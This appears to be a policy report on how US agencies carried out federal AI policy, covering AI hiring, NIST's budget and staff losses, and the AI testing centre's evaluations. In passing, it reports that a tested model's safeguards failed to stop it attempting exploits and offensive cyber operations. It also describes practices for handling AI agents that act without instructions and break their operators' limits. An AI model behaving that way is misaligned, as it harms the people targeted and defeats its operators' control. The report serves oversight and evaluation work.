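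Political attention probably helped too. Congress had held hearings after the earlier Stanford study, and agencies knew that outsiders were tracking their compliance. Most of the deadlines also fell while Biden was still in office, whereas Trump had signed the 2020 order after losing reelection. No one has measured how much each factor contributed.

### The AI hiring drive

The order also launched a National AI Talent Surge to bring specialists into government. OPM let agencies hire for AI posts without the usual rating and ranking of candidates, and make temporary appointments of up to four years. In the month after the order, AI-related applications to the government's technology fellowships and similar programmes rose by an average of 288 percent.

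Agencies and these programmes had hired more than 172 people by the end of March 2024, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The White House reported more than 200 hires in July and more than 250 in October, close to what the task force had planned for the end of August. Agencies supplied many of the numbers themselves, and the total included "AI-enabling" staff such as lawyers, programme managers and recruiters.

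It is unclear how far along the drive was by then. In July 2024 the administration said it was nearly halfway to a goal of 500 hires by September 2025, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. But the task force's report describes the 500 as additional people whom agencies planned to hire, and Lawfare likewise describes them as hires for the year from September 2024. If so, most of the hiring was still to come when the administration changed. Agencies also told the task force that they needed over 350 more people than they planned to hire. These figures all exclude Defense, which planned to hire thousands.

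The new staff were also easy to lose. Presidential Innovation Fellows served for a year, and many new employees in ordinary posts were on probation, which can last up to three years and makes dismissal simpler. In a comment that Stanford Law School reproduced, Daniel Ho, who co-wrote both Stanford studies, warned that the surge could become a "talent blip" without a forecast of needs and the AI job classification that OPM still had to produce.

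The Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce in early 2025. By April, most of the more than 200 AI experts hired under Biden had gone, according to former Biden administration officials, who gave no exact count (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). Some of the experts had been looking for ways to shorten Social Security waiting times or simplify tax filing, TIME reported. A year later, Brookings still could not tell how many of the new AI staff had left because they were easy to dismiss, though it pointed to departures from the government's own technology teams.

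Agencies then posted fewer AI jobs. Brookings counted 318 technical job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. It found only 160 listings for full-time jobs that required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. Hiring fell across the government too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported more than 387,000 departures and roughly 123,000 hires between Trump's inauguration and March 2026.

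The Trump administration also says it wants more technical talent, and has announced a US Tech Force that recruits people for two years. Brookings considers this kind of fixed-term recruitment helpful but insufficient. The staff losses are weak evidence about the effects of missing money, because agencies had found ways to pay the new staff and lost many of them when the new administration chose to shrink the workforce.

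### The research computing pilot

The order gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource. The resource is meant to give AI researchers and students access to computing power, data and other support that many universities cannot afford. NSF opened the pilot in January 2024, and the Stanford researchers could confirm the launch without relying on the White House.

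NSF could move this fast because 10 other federal agencies and 25 partners outside government contributed resources, so it did not have to build anything large first. By October 2024 the pilot had given more than 150 research teams in 34 states access to computing and other AI resources, according to the White House. The teams worked on subjects such as deepfake detection, AI safety and medical diagnosis.

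Partners' contributions were enough for a pilot, but they are a weak basis for a permanent service because partners can decide each year how much to give. Legislators have since moved to give the resource its own funding. The House passed a fiscal 2026 spending bill with $30 million for it, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied for the funding. Fiscal 2026 began about 20 months after NSF opened the pilot.

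### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Some of its deadlines had not yet arrived, and the longest, at 540 days, fell in April 2025. The major agencies' AI strategies were not yet due either.

On the order's first anniversary, Axios (2024) predicted that agencies would carry out most of it before any new president could repeal it. That was a fair forecast for much of the paperwork, and several of the structures lasted too. Brookings found that when OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, it kept the Chief AI Officers, the AI use case inventories and many of the changes to how agencies buy AI. The officers were easy to keep. They had caused little controversy, and members of both parties had proposed writing the post into law, according to FedScoop's *Stanford report*. Most of them also had another job already, so agencies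 needed few extra resources to keep the title.

The inventories were safer still, because the 2022 defence law required them whatever happened to the order. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in them, 69 percent more than in 2024 and about five times the 2023 total. Some of that growth came from clearer reporting instructions.

OMB did change which uses need extra safeguards. Biden's rules covered uses that controlled or significantly influenced decisions affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed this to "high-impact" uses, where AI is the principal basis for a decision. Brookings matched about 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged under the old rules, 175 kept the stricter label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice.

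Agencies still have to report how they test and monitor high-impact systems, but the reports for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 left out some of the required information on how the agency was managing the risks.

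## What could the US standards agency deliver with its staff and budget?

The 2023 order told most agencies to name officials and publish plans, but it told NIST to write technical guidance. NIST finished three of its five main documents on the day they were due, in a year when Congress cut its laboratory funding. Since 2025 it has issued mostly drafts and outlines. Its laboratory funding has fallen only slightly in that time, but it has lost more than 700 staff.

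Much of NIST's AI guidance comes from its Information Technology Laboratory, which also handles cybersecurity. CAISI, the testing centre, is a separate part of NIST with its own tasks and about $10 million a year.

### The documents the 2023 order required

The order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST 240 or 270 days to produce its main documents. NIST published drafts of four of them on 29 April 2024, about halfway through the budget year.

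| Document | Due | Issued | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI profile, a guide to the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content | 26 July 2024 | 26 July 2024 | Final |
| Secure software practices for generative AI | 26 July 2024 | 26 July 2024 | Final |
| Plan for global engagement on AI standards | 26 July 2024 | 26 July 2024 | Final |
| Report on reducing the risks of synthetic content, such as deepfakes | 26 June 2024 | 20 November 2024 | Final |
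| Guidance on managing the risk that people misuse powerful AI models | 26 July 2024 | First draft 26 July 2024, second draft January 2025 | Still a draft when Trump revoked the order |

White House officials may have received a version of the synthetic content report on time, even though it appears late. The order told the Commerce Department to send the report to the White House but did not require the department to publish it.

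The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, wrote the misuse guidance. NIST listed the first draft among its responses to the order's testing instructions. It also listed Dioptra, free software for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system, and ARIA, a testing programme launched in May 2024 to study AI's effects on people and society. Developers could use the draft guidance immediately, but NIST had not finalised any of the guidelines the order had asked for.

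NIST had a head start on two of the documents. The generative AI profile extends NIST's January 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, and the software guidance adds to an existing framework for secure development. The firm deadline probably helped too. NIST took about three months to go from public draft to final text on three documents, including the public comment period.

### The standards tasks since 2025

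The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave NIST a longer list and no due dates. NIST (2026), in a March presentation to its outside advisory committee, said that the plan named it in more than 25 of over 90 recommended actions. Some of these belong to CAISI. The main tasks that involve guidance, standards or public test programmes stood as follows:

| Task | Latest public step | Stage reached |
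|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for high-security AI data centres | Draft SP 800-239, July 2026 | Security analysis, in draft |
| Revised AI Risk Management Framework | On NIST's list of future work in March 2026 | Not yet issued at that point |
| Cybersecurity profile for AI | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Draft |
| Security controls for AI systems | Concept paper, August 2025; outline, January 2026 | Outline |
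| "Zero drafts" of AI standards | Two outlines by March 2026 | Outline |
| Guidance on benchmark tests of language models (CAISI) | Draft open for comment until 31 March 2026 | Draft |
| Deepfake benchmark for forensic examiners | First test kit planned for September 2026 | In development in March 2026 |
| AI Technology Evaluation, a testing platform | Launch in July 2026, testing from August | Open to volunteers |

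NIST's data centre work shows that a published document can fall well short of what a directive asks for. In March, NIST planned to hold a workshop, analyse where existing security standards fall short for AI, draft a baseline standard with stricter add-ons, and then publish a matching set of security controls. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a draft of the analysis. It compares AI data centres with older supercomputing centres, identifies threats and outlines possible solutions. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the draft as implementing the Action Plan's call for new technical standards. That is generous, since NIST had not yet drafted the baseline standard a year after the plan. NIST shared responsibility for the task with the defence department, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council.

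NIST has two overlapping projects on securing AI systems. One adapts its general cybersecurity framework to AI, with a preliminary draft released in December 2025 (NIST, 2025). The other selects security controls from the catalogue that federal agencies already use and adjusts them for particular uses of AI. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) describes the concept paper for the second project, which covers generative models, predictive systems and AI agents and had reached the outline stage five months later.

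The framework revision is the oddest delay. The Action Plan directed NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. An editor could do this in a few days, so lack of money can hardly explain why NIST had still not revised the framework eight months later. NIST may be planning a wider rewrite, which would take longer and need consultation.

NIST launched its new evaluation platform in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, researchers submit models for testing on data that NIST keeps private, so developers cannot have trained on the answers. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The service is useful but narrow, and it covers only models that people volunteer. A separate NIST series tests systems that generate content and systems that detect it. NIST scheduled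 rounds on text and image watermarks for October 2026, but had set no dates for its image and audio rounds.

The two tables don't allow a fair comparison between administrations. The 2023 order set deadlines for documents, while several of the newer tasks are continuing programmes, and the Action Plan's only instruction on the deepfake benchmark was to "consider developing" it. Still, NIST took about nine months to turn the 2023 order into three final documents, while most of its standards work in the eight months after the Action Plan got no further than a draft.

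### Why a record budget left less for the laboratories

NIST's total budget rose 60 percent in fiscal 2026, to $1,847.1 million, while the money for its own research fell. Earmarks account for the difference. These are sums that legislators direct to named projects in their states and districts, and NIST passes them on to outside recipients.

The figures are in millions of dollars, by fiscal year. Those for 2026 and 2027 come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), and those for earlier years come from *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025).

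| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 890.5 | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's buildings | 130.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| **Total without earmarks** | **1,232.5** | **1,157.0** | **1,157.0** | **1,183.9** | **854.0** | **1,025.2** |
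| Earmarks | 394.8 | 303.0 | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| **Total** | **1,627.3** | **1,460.0** | **1,157.0** | **1,847.1** | **854.0** | **1,299.8** |

NIST's $1,847.1 million for 2026 included earmarks of $405.3 million in the research account and $257.9 million in the construction account, which left $1,183.9 million for its own work. Of that, $212 million was for programmes that help manufacturers and $128 million was for buildings. The laboratories got the remaining $843.9 million, about $13 million less than in 2025.

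The $13 million cut is easy to miss because the research account grew by $392 million overall, as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reported. That increase consists of $405 million in new earmarks minus the cut.

Earmarks also create work for NIST, whose staff must award and oversee $405 million in grants for other organizations' projects. According to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026), the construction earmarks allow 1 percent for administration and the research earmarks allow nothing.

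The 2024 cut matters more here because NIST did most of its work on Biden's AI order in fiscal 2024, which began four weeks before he signed it. NIST had asked for an extra $20 million for critical and emerging technologies, including $5 million for AI research, according to *Can NIST get it all done?* in Government Executive. Congress instead cut laboratory funding by $33.3 million, or almost 4 percent. By 2026 the laboratories had 5 percent less than in 2023, before adjusting for inflation.

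The explanatory statement for 2026 directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI, which left at least $45 million for other AI work. The $55 million comes out of the laboratory budget and makes up about 6.5 percent of it. The provision therefore protected AI work from the cut but gave the laboratories as a whole no extra money for hiring.

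For 2027 the administration proposed $17 million more for AI, all of it for CAISI, while cutting the laboratories' total budget by $114.7 million. The laboratories' work outside CAISI would then lose about $132 million, or 16 percent. NIST said it would protect AI, quantum science, biotechnology, communications, cybersecurity and its measurement services, so the remaining fields would lose much more than 16 percent. As of June 2026, the House bill gave the laboratories slightly less than the president had requested. It also restored the manufacturing programme he wanted to end and added $274.6 million in earmarks.

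Congress has exceeded the president's budget request before. For 2026 the president requested $707.2 million for NIST's laboratories, and Congress approved $843.9 million. But Congress did not finish the appropriation until late January, almost four months into the fiscal year, and at the end of March NIST was still waiting for the executive branch to approve its spending plan.

### Staff losses and old buildings

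NIST's workforce shrank by 17 percent in the year after Trump took office, according to government personnel data analysed in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). More than 700 people left. Only about 80 used the deferred resignation programme, which paid staff for several months after they agreed to go. Others took early retirement or buyouts. The data show no formal layoffs at NIST, but it did cut probationary staff. A government-wide hiring freeze kept it from replacing most of the people who left.

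The Information Technology Laboratory lost a larger share of its staff than NIST as a whole. It lost about 89 people in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Its Computer Security Division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and lost more than 20 percent of them by that spring, including its chief and the leaders of two of its groups, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

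Appropriations did not force these losses. The laboratories had exactly the same funding in 2025 as in 2024, and most of the departures came before Congress made its small cut for 2026. The administration was trying to shrink the workforce. The prospect of deep budget cuts may have persuaded some people to leave, but NIST could still have paid them.

The shortage of money for NIST's buildings is real and much older. Most of the buildings are over 50 years old. In March 2026 officials put the maintenance backlog at $1.7 billion and the full cost of modernising at $5 billion, which is 50 times the average annual facilities budget. Vanek (2026), in *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness*, counted $678 million of the backlog as critical to NIST's mission. Routine upkeep costs $53 million a year, which left $75 million for repairs in the 2026 budget, up from $34 million in 2025.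 At the 2026 rate, NIST would need nine years to clear the critical repairs alone, assuming no new ones arose.

NIST's buildings probably have little to do with late AI guidance, which people can write in an ordinary office. They matter more to research that needs steady power, temperature and humidity. They also limit what the agency can do with a budget increase, because construction money is in a separate account.

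### How a shortage reaches a standard

In the United States, private bodies write most technical standards and companies choose whether to follow them. According to *Bolstering American Leadership in Standards* (Evans and Leaman, 2026), NIST scientists do the measurement research behind a standard, sit on or lead the committees that write it, and coordinate the positions of federal agencies. Some international bodies give each country one vote, while others admit individuals or organisations directly. NIST cannot impose its text on any of them, so its influence depends on sending experts who keep attending for years.

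A shortage of staff can therefore do harm before any deadline passes. When an expert leaves, NIST may lose a committee seat, the contacts that came with it and the memory of why the committee chose a particular wording. Money alone does not replace these quickly. This has plausibly happened in AI, given the losses in the Information Technology Laboratory, but there is no public count of the AI committee posts that NIST has given up. In June 2026 NIST was still developing an analysis of gaps in standards resources, but a funding increase in 2023 had led to a new programme to support staff who propose work on international standards.

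Unfinished drafts are easier to see. A first draft is perhaps half the job, because staff then have to read the comments, settle disagreements and revise. A call for views on the security of AI agents drew about 400 submissions. The data centre analysis has two named authors, who will have to deal with any comments it received.

The zero drafts are meant to save standards bodies time. NIST writes a full preliminary text with public input and gives it to a standards committee to work from. NIST announced the project in March 2025 and chose two topics, the testing of AI systems and the documentation of models and datasets. A year later it had an outline for each but not the full texts. The project moves much of the early drafting from industry committees to NIST, which is awkward for a laboratory that has just lost a quarter of its staff. However, the pace is weak evidence of a staff shortage,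 because wide consultation is also slow and European bodies have missed their dates for AI standards too.

NIST relies heavily on outsiders for the rest of its AI work. More than 290 organisations belong to its AI consortium, and companies and universities share private benchmarks and data with CAISI. Legislators have proposed a foundation that could raise private money for NIST. The American standards system would depend on companies even if NIST were well funded, so their role doesn't prove that the agency is short of resources. But a short-staffed agency has fewer people who can check what outsiders supply, and that creates a risk. Companies can afford to send experts to the meetings that matter to them, and those experts have reason to prefer standards that their employers already meet.

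### Did AI work push out other work?

The National Vulnerability Database looks at first like a clear case of displacement. It is a public catalogue of software security flaws, run by the same laboratory that writes much of NIST's AI guidance. Analysts add a severity score and a list of affected products to each entry. This step, called enrichment, helps security teams decide what to fix first. The backlog of entries awaiting enrichment grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

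The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the backlog to contracting problems, not to Biden's AI order or the staff cuts. The backlog began in February 2024, while NIST was busy with the order and a year before the cuts. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor would not be eligible for a new contract, which was reserved for small businesses, because a larger company had bought the contractor. NIST still let the old contract lapse before it had a replacement. A new contract started in May 2024, and the new analysts were not fully trained until November.

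Lost funding did contribute. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had supplied nearly $3.8 million in fiscal 2023, about half the database's funding, and did not renew it the next year. The NIST division chief in charge was unwilling to ask for more, citing competing priorities in the laboratory. NIST's leaders moved money to the project only after enrichment had been effectively stalled for more than a month. The missing sum was less than half a percent of NIST's laboratory budget, so NIST could have covered it sooner if it had wanted to. The inspector general does not say what the competing priorities were, so they may or may not have included AI.

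Poor planning made the backlog worse. NIST promised to clear it by September 2024, which would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month. It has never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and the inspector general estimated that even a fully trained team working on nothing else would have processed about 5,300. CISA meanwhile started its own enrichment programme, and the two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times.

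NIST accepted the recommendations but objected to the report. Its lawyers argued that the inspector general had ignored both the legal duties behind the database and the surge in reported flaws that came with the rise of AI. NIST (2026) said that submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and that it enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year. NIST was able to increase its output while its workforce shrank partly because contractors do the enrichment.

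In April 2026 NIST responded to a shortage of capacity by ending its attempt to enrich every entry. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and others that could do widespread damage, and it has moved most of the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely scoring flaws that the submitter had already scored, so it now relies more on outsiders' scores. NIST had earlier defended its own scores by saying that submitters might be biased, though the inspector general said NIST offered no evidence of this.

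Encryption testing gives better evidence about the effect of losing staff. NIST checks whether commercial products use approved encryption correctly before federal agencies rely on them. The last 30 validations took 348 days on average. The programme had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. But according to CyberScoop, its manager, David Hawes, told a federal advisory board meeting that the progress came "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be in much better shape if people had stayed. This is his judgement of his own programme, not a measurement, but he had little reason to invent it because he was reporting an improvement.

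Budget cuts have reduced work elsewhere at NIST. Its neutron research centre, one of two major ones in the country, closed five instruments even though researchers were requesting two to three times as much instrument time as it could offer. According to Vanek's presentation, which the centre's director shared, the closures resulted from recent budget cuts in general. Nothing suggests that the money went to AI.

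### Which warnings came true?

People outside NIST have predicted trouble for years. In early 2024, Heather West of the law firm Venable told Nextgov/FCW that NIST's resource constraints would "become very clear at some point", according to Government Executive. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, said NIST's funding was small relative to its responsibilities. In July 2024, NIST delivered three final documents on time. The warnings were wrong about those documents, or at least premature, but nobody has measured what other work NIST put off to finish them.

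The warnings grew stronger when staff began leaving in 2025. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official who now runs an AI company, expected NIST to produce significantly less research that industry could use, with a narrower scope and less impact. A former NIST official said staff had already been overworked and short of resources for the tasks in executive orders and laws. But one person familiar with the cryptography team, which had lost only one member, called it "very solid". By early 2026, NIST had tested its first product with encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

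The staff losses, the closed neutron instruments and the vulnerability backlog are well documented, although mismanagement explains much of the backlog. There is less evidence about AI standards. NIST has plenty of drafts and few finished texts, but officials have not publicly blamed any particular AI delay on a lack of people or money. Kevin Stine, who directs the Information Technology Laboratory, said that the constraints had forced the lab to focus on fewer priorities and that it would "adequately resource" emerging technologies and the administration's priorities, both of which include AI.

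### How much of the shortage is a choice?

NIST can move a good deal of money to AI without asking Congress for more. IFP considers most of NIST's research account flexible. The laboratories' share of that account was $843.9 million in 2026, and 5 percent of that share would be $42 million, almost enough to double the minimum for AI work outside CAISI.

NIST has used this freedom on a small scale. In 2025, with no increase from Congress, it planned to put $10 million of its basic laboratory funding into AI research, testing methods and standards, and another $8 million into quantum science. In 2026 it protected its priority fields and spread the cut over everything else, according to Gates and Szakal's March *NIST Budget Update* (2026). So when an AI task at NIST is short of money, part of the reason is that officials gave something else higher priority.

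This argument has limits. According to Federal Budget IQ, the 2026 spending law required agencies to follow the explanatory statement and barred them from cutting the programmes it lists, or reprogramming their funds, without the committees' approval. The account is therefore less flexible than a lump sum normally is. Much of the money also pays for scientists and equipment that NIST needs for other duties, including measurement services that industry depends on.

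NIST also cannot use its budget to add AI experts whenever it wants. A specialist in neutron scattering cannot take over a draft on AI security, and a hiring freeze can keep a post empty even when there is money to fill it. In March 2026, NIST's AI managers asked the advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

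## What has the US AI testing centre done on about $10 million a year?

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, on a budget that would pay for two or three dozen specialists. It had also signed testing agreements with five leading developers, reported on Chinese models and drafted guidance on how to test AI. Several of its assigned tasks have no public result, probably partly because it has too few people. The setbacks that drew most attention in 2026 had causes other than money. The centre lost two directors in about three months, and officials told it to pause its public reports.

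### More tasks, the same appropriation

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed his AI order. The institute started without its own appropriation. Congress then provided $10 million a year for fiscal 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The institute kept taking on more tasks. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models. In October Biden told the institute, in a national security memorandum on AI, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The memorandum also called for agencies to work together, and a month later the institute set up a task force on testing AI for national security risks, known as TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S.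 Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy brought in ten of its national laboratories.

TRAINS gives the institute expertise it could not have afforded to hire, such as knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons, because each member contributes its own specialists and equipment. The arrangement survived the change of president, with more than 10 agencies taking part by May 2026.

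NIST cut probationary employees in 2025, a particular risk for the centre because it was new and had many recent hires. The Associated Press later reported departures from the centre but gave no number. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he also shifted its focus to national security and foreign competitors. The AI Action Plan added more work the next month, including research on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

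The centre took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's September 2026 order on terminology. It received no new money with the change, and in November the Associated Press still put its budget at $10 million a year.

### What the centre has produced

These are the main public outputs. Most of them appear on the list of announcements that NIST keeps for the centre.

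| Date | Output |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Late 2024 | Joint test of an American model with the British institute before its release |
| September 2025 | Evaluation of several DeepSeek models |
| February 2026 | Launch of an initiative on standards for AI agents |
| Early 2026 | Draft guidance on benchmark tests; reports on the statistics of model testing and on monitoring AI after release |
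| Spring 2026 | Agreements with the General Services Administration, on testing AI that agencies buy, and with the nonprofit OpenMined |
| May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro; testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai; joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot |
| August 2026 or later | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
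| October 2026 | Practices for handling incidents with AI agents, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA |
| November 2026 | Draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using AI |

The centre can work quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the centre completed its 21-page report 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) when it was released. Its overall abilities matched those of an OpenAI model about six months older, and its hacking skills matched those of an Anthropic model about four months older. Officials who set export controls need this sort of comparison, and it is hard to get from companies with an interest in the answer.

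More worryingly, the two institutes found in their joint test of Kimi K3 that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

The guidance is also practical, though most of it is unfinished. The October document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) by NIST, NSA and CISA, gives developers ten voluntary practices for when an AI agent takes significant actions without instructions and breaks its operator's limits. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, including reporting to the government. The document is marked version 1.0, so developers can treat it as finished. The uplift guidance is a draft, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comments until 22 February 2027.

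The agent standards work is also at an early stage. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out the aim of letting people trust agents that act on their behalf and letting different agents work together. Such an initiative starts the process of writing standards and can take years to produce one.

The public has seen few of the test results. In early May 2026 the centre said it had done more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported, but NIST's list shows only a handful published by then. Companies that hand over unreleased models presumably expect confidentiality. Without the results, outsiders cannot judge the quality of most of the centre's testing. Most results were already private before anyone told the centre to stop publishing.

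### Assigned tasks with no public result

The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its standing duties, and the AI Action Plan assigned others. The table compares both sets of duties with what was public about them in early December 2026.

| Task | Public result |
|---|---|
| Write guidance on measuring and securing AI | One finished set of incident practices, two reports on testing and monitoring, and several drafts |
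| Arrange and run voluntary tests of American models | Agreements with five companies, but almost no published results |
| Assess the abilities and security of foreign models | Reports on DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models |
| Assess Chinese models for censorship and party talking points | Missing from the latest reports, according to a congressional letter |
| Track foreign AI adoption and international competition | Comparisons within reports on models, but no separate report |
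| Look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour | No separate report |
| Work with other agencies on testing | TRAINS, the agreement with GSA and the October practices |
| Represent American interests abroad | Joint tests with Britain and a list of testing practices from an international network of institutes |
| Work with DARPA, the military research agency, on understanding and controlling AI | None on NIST's list |
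| Help run AI hackathons | None on NIST's list |
| Help set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure share AI threats | None on NIST's list |

A blank here may hide classified or unpublished work, especially on backdoors. It is less likely to hide a hackathon, which needs public participants.

The centre's output is consistent with a small staff. It has published most on defined jobs that one team can finish, such as testing a newly released model or writing a draft. It has least to show for work that needs a permanent team or a partner's long-term attention. IFP, the think tank that costed the centre's tasks, similarly expected that even with $26 million a year the centre would be unable to work with DARPA or run hackathons, and could do very little on the threat-sharing centre.

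Searching for backdoors is also difficult because, according to IFP, it is an open research problem, so nobody knows how many staff it would take to do it reliably. With more money, the centre could make more attempts but might still have no method it could trust.

### Why the centre stopped publishing some of its results

In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story.

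The order, number 14409 of 2 June, directs the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. It also lets the NSA director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The centre leads unclassified evaluations, so its public reports could have overlapped with a process the administration wanted to keep secret. That is the most plausible reason for the pause, but the administration has not explained the pause in any detail. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre in November.

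The pause was short for Chinese models. The centre's GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, a month after the Journal's story. The Kimi K3 assessment followed that same month, and the GLM-5.3 assessment came after that model's release in August. NIST's list includes three model assessments and two guidance documents from after June. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report published by ABC News, therefore goes too far in stating that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

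The last public assessment of an American model on NIST's list is the joint test with Britain in late 2024. This gap began long before the June order, but the order makes new public assessments less likely because the classified process is meant to cover American companies' most advanced models.

The centre has also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to a letter from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The AI Action Plan called for the centre to do this research and publish it "as appropriate". Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship at all. The phrase "as appropriate" lets the administration withhold the results, so the centre may have done the research without publishing it.

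Senators from both parties have objected. In Budd (2026), a Republican senator praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging whether a model threatens national security were opaque (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

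The secrecy extends beyond the centre. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement with the group in September. A lack of money does not explain withholding a finished policy document or test report, because putting either on a website costs very little.

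### Three leaders in four months

The centre has had no permanent director since July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April, but the White House had him removed after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported that his successor, Chris Fall, left after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Khanna's letter describes Fall's departure as a resignation in one place and an ousting in another. The Commerce Department confirmed only that he was leaving.

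Raman already runs all of NIST, so he now leads the centre part-time, like the Chief AI Officers at many agencies. An acting head can keep existing tests going but has a harder time recruiting senior researchers or arguing for a larger budget, particularly when the centre is competing with the rest of an agency he also runs.

The White House has meanwhile taken more control. In October it was planning to have three senior officials from the centre report to Michael Kratsios, who heads OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

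The Associated Press described the new arrangement as informal, citing two former officials. The centre remains part of the Commerce Department and its official duties have not changed. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others expect staff working closer to the president to have more influence and perhaps more money.

So far there is little sign of either. The centre issued its incident practices within days of the news and its uplift draft the following month, and nobody has produced evidence that officials changed a finding. But the June pause had already shown that the White House could decide what the centre published, and outsiders cannot check unpublished results. The new reporting line makes that control more direct.

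The centre's influence was weak even under the old arrangement. In mid-2026 the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer found that the centre played only a minor role in these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company had to take it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The outcome depended more on a contest among senior officials, business leaders and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Neither the government nor the companies have any legal duty to act on the centre's findings.

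### Which budget figure is right?

Published figures for the centre's budget range from $10 million to $28 million, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most that Congress told NIST to spend on the centre in fiscal 2026 |
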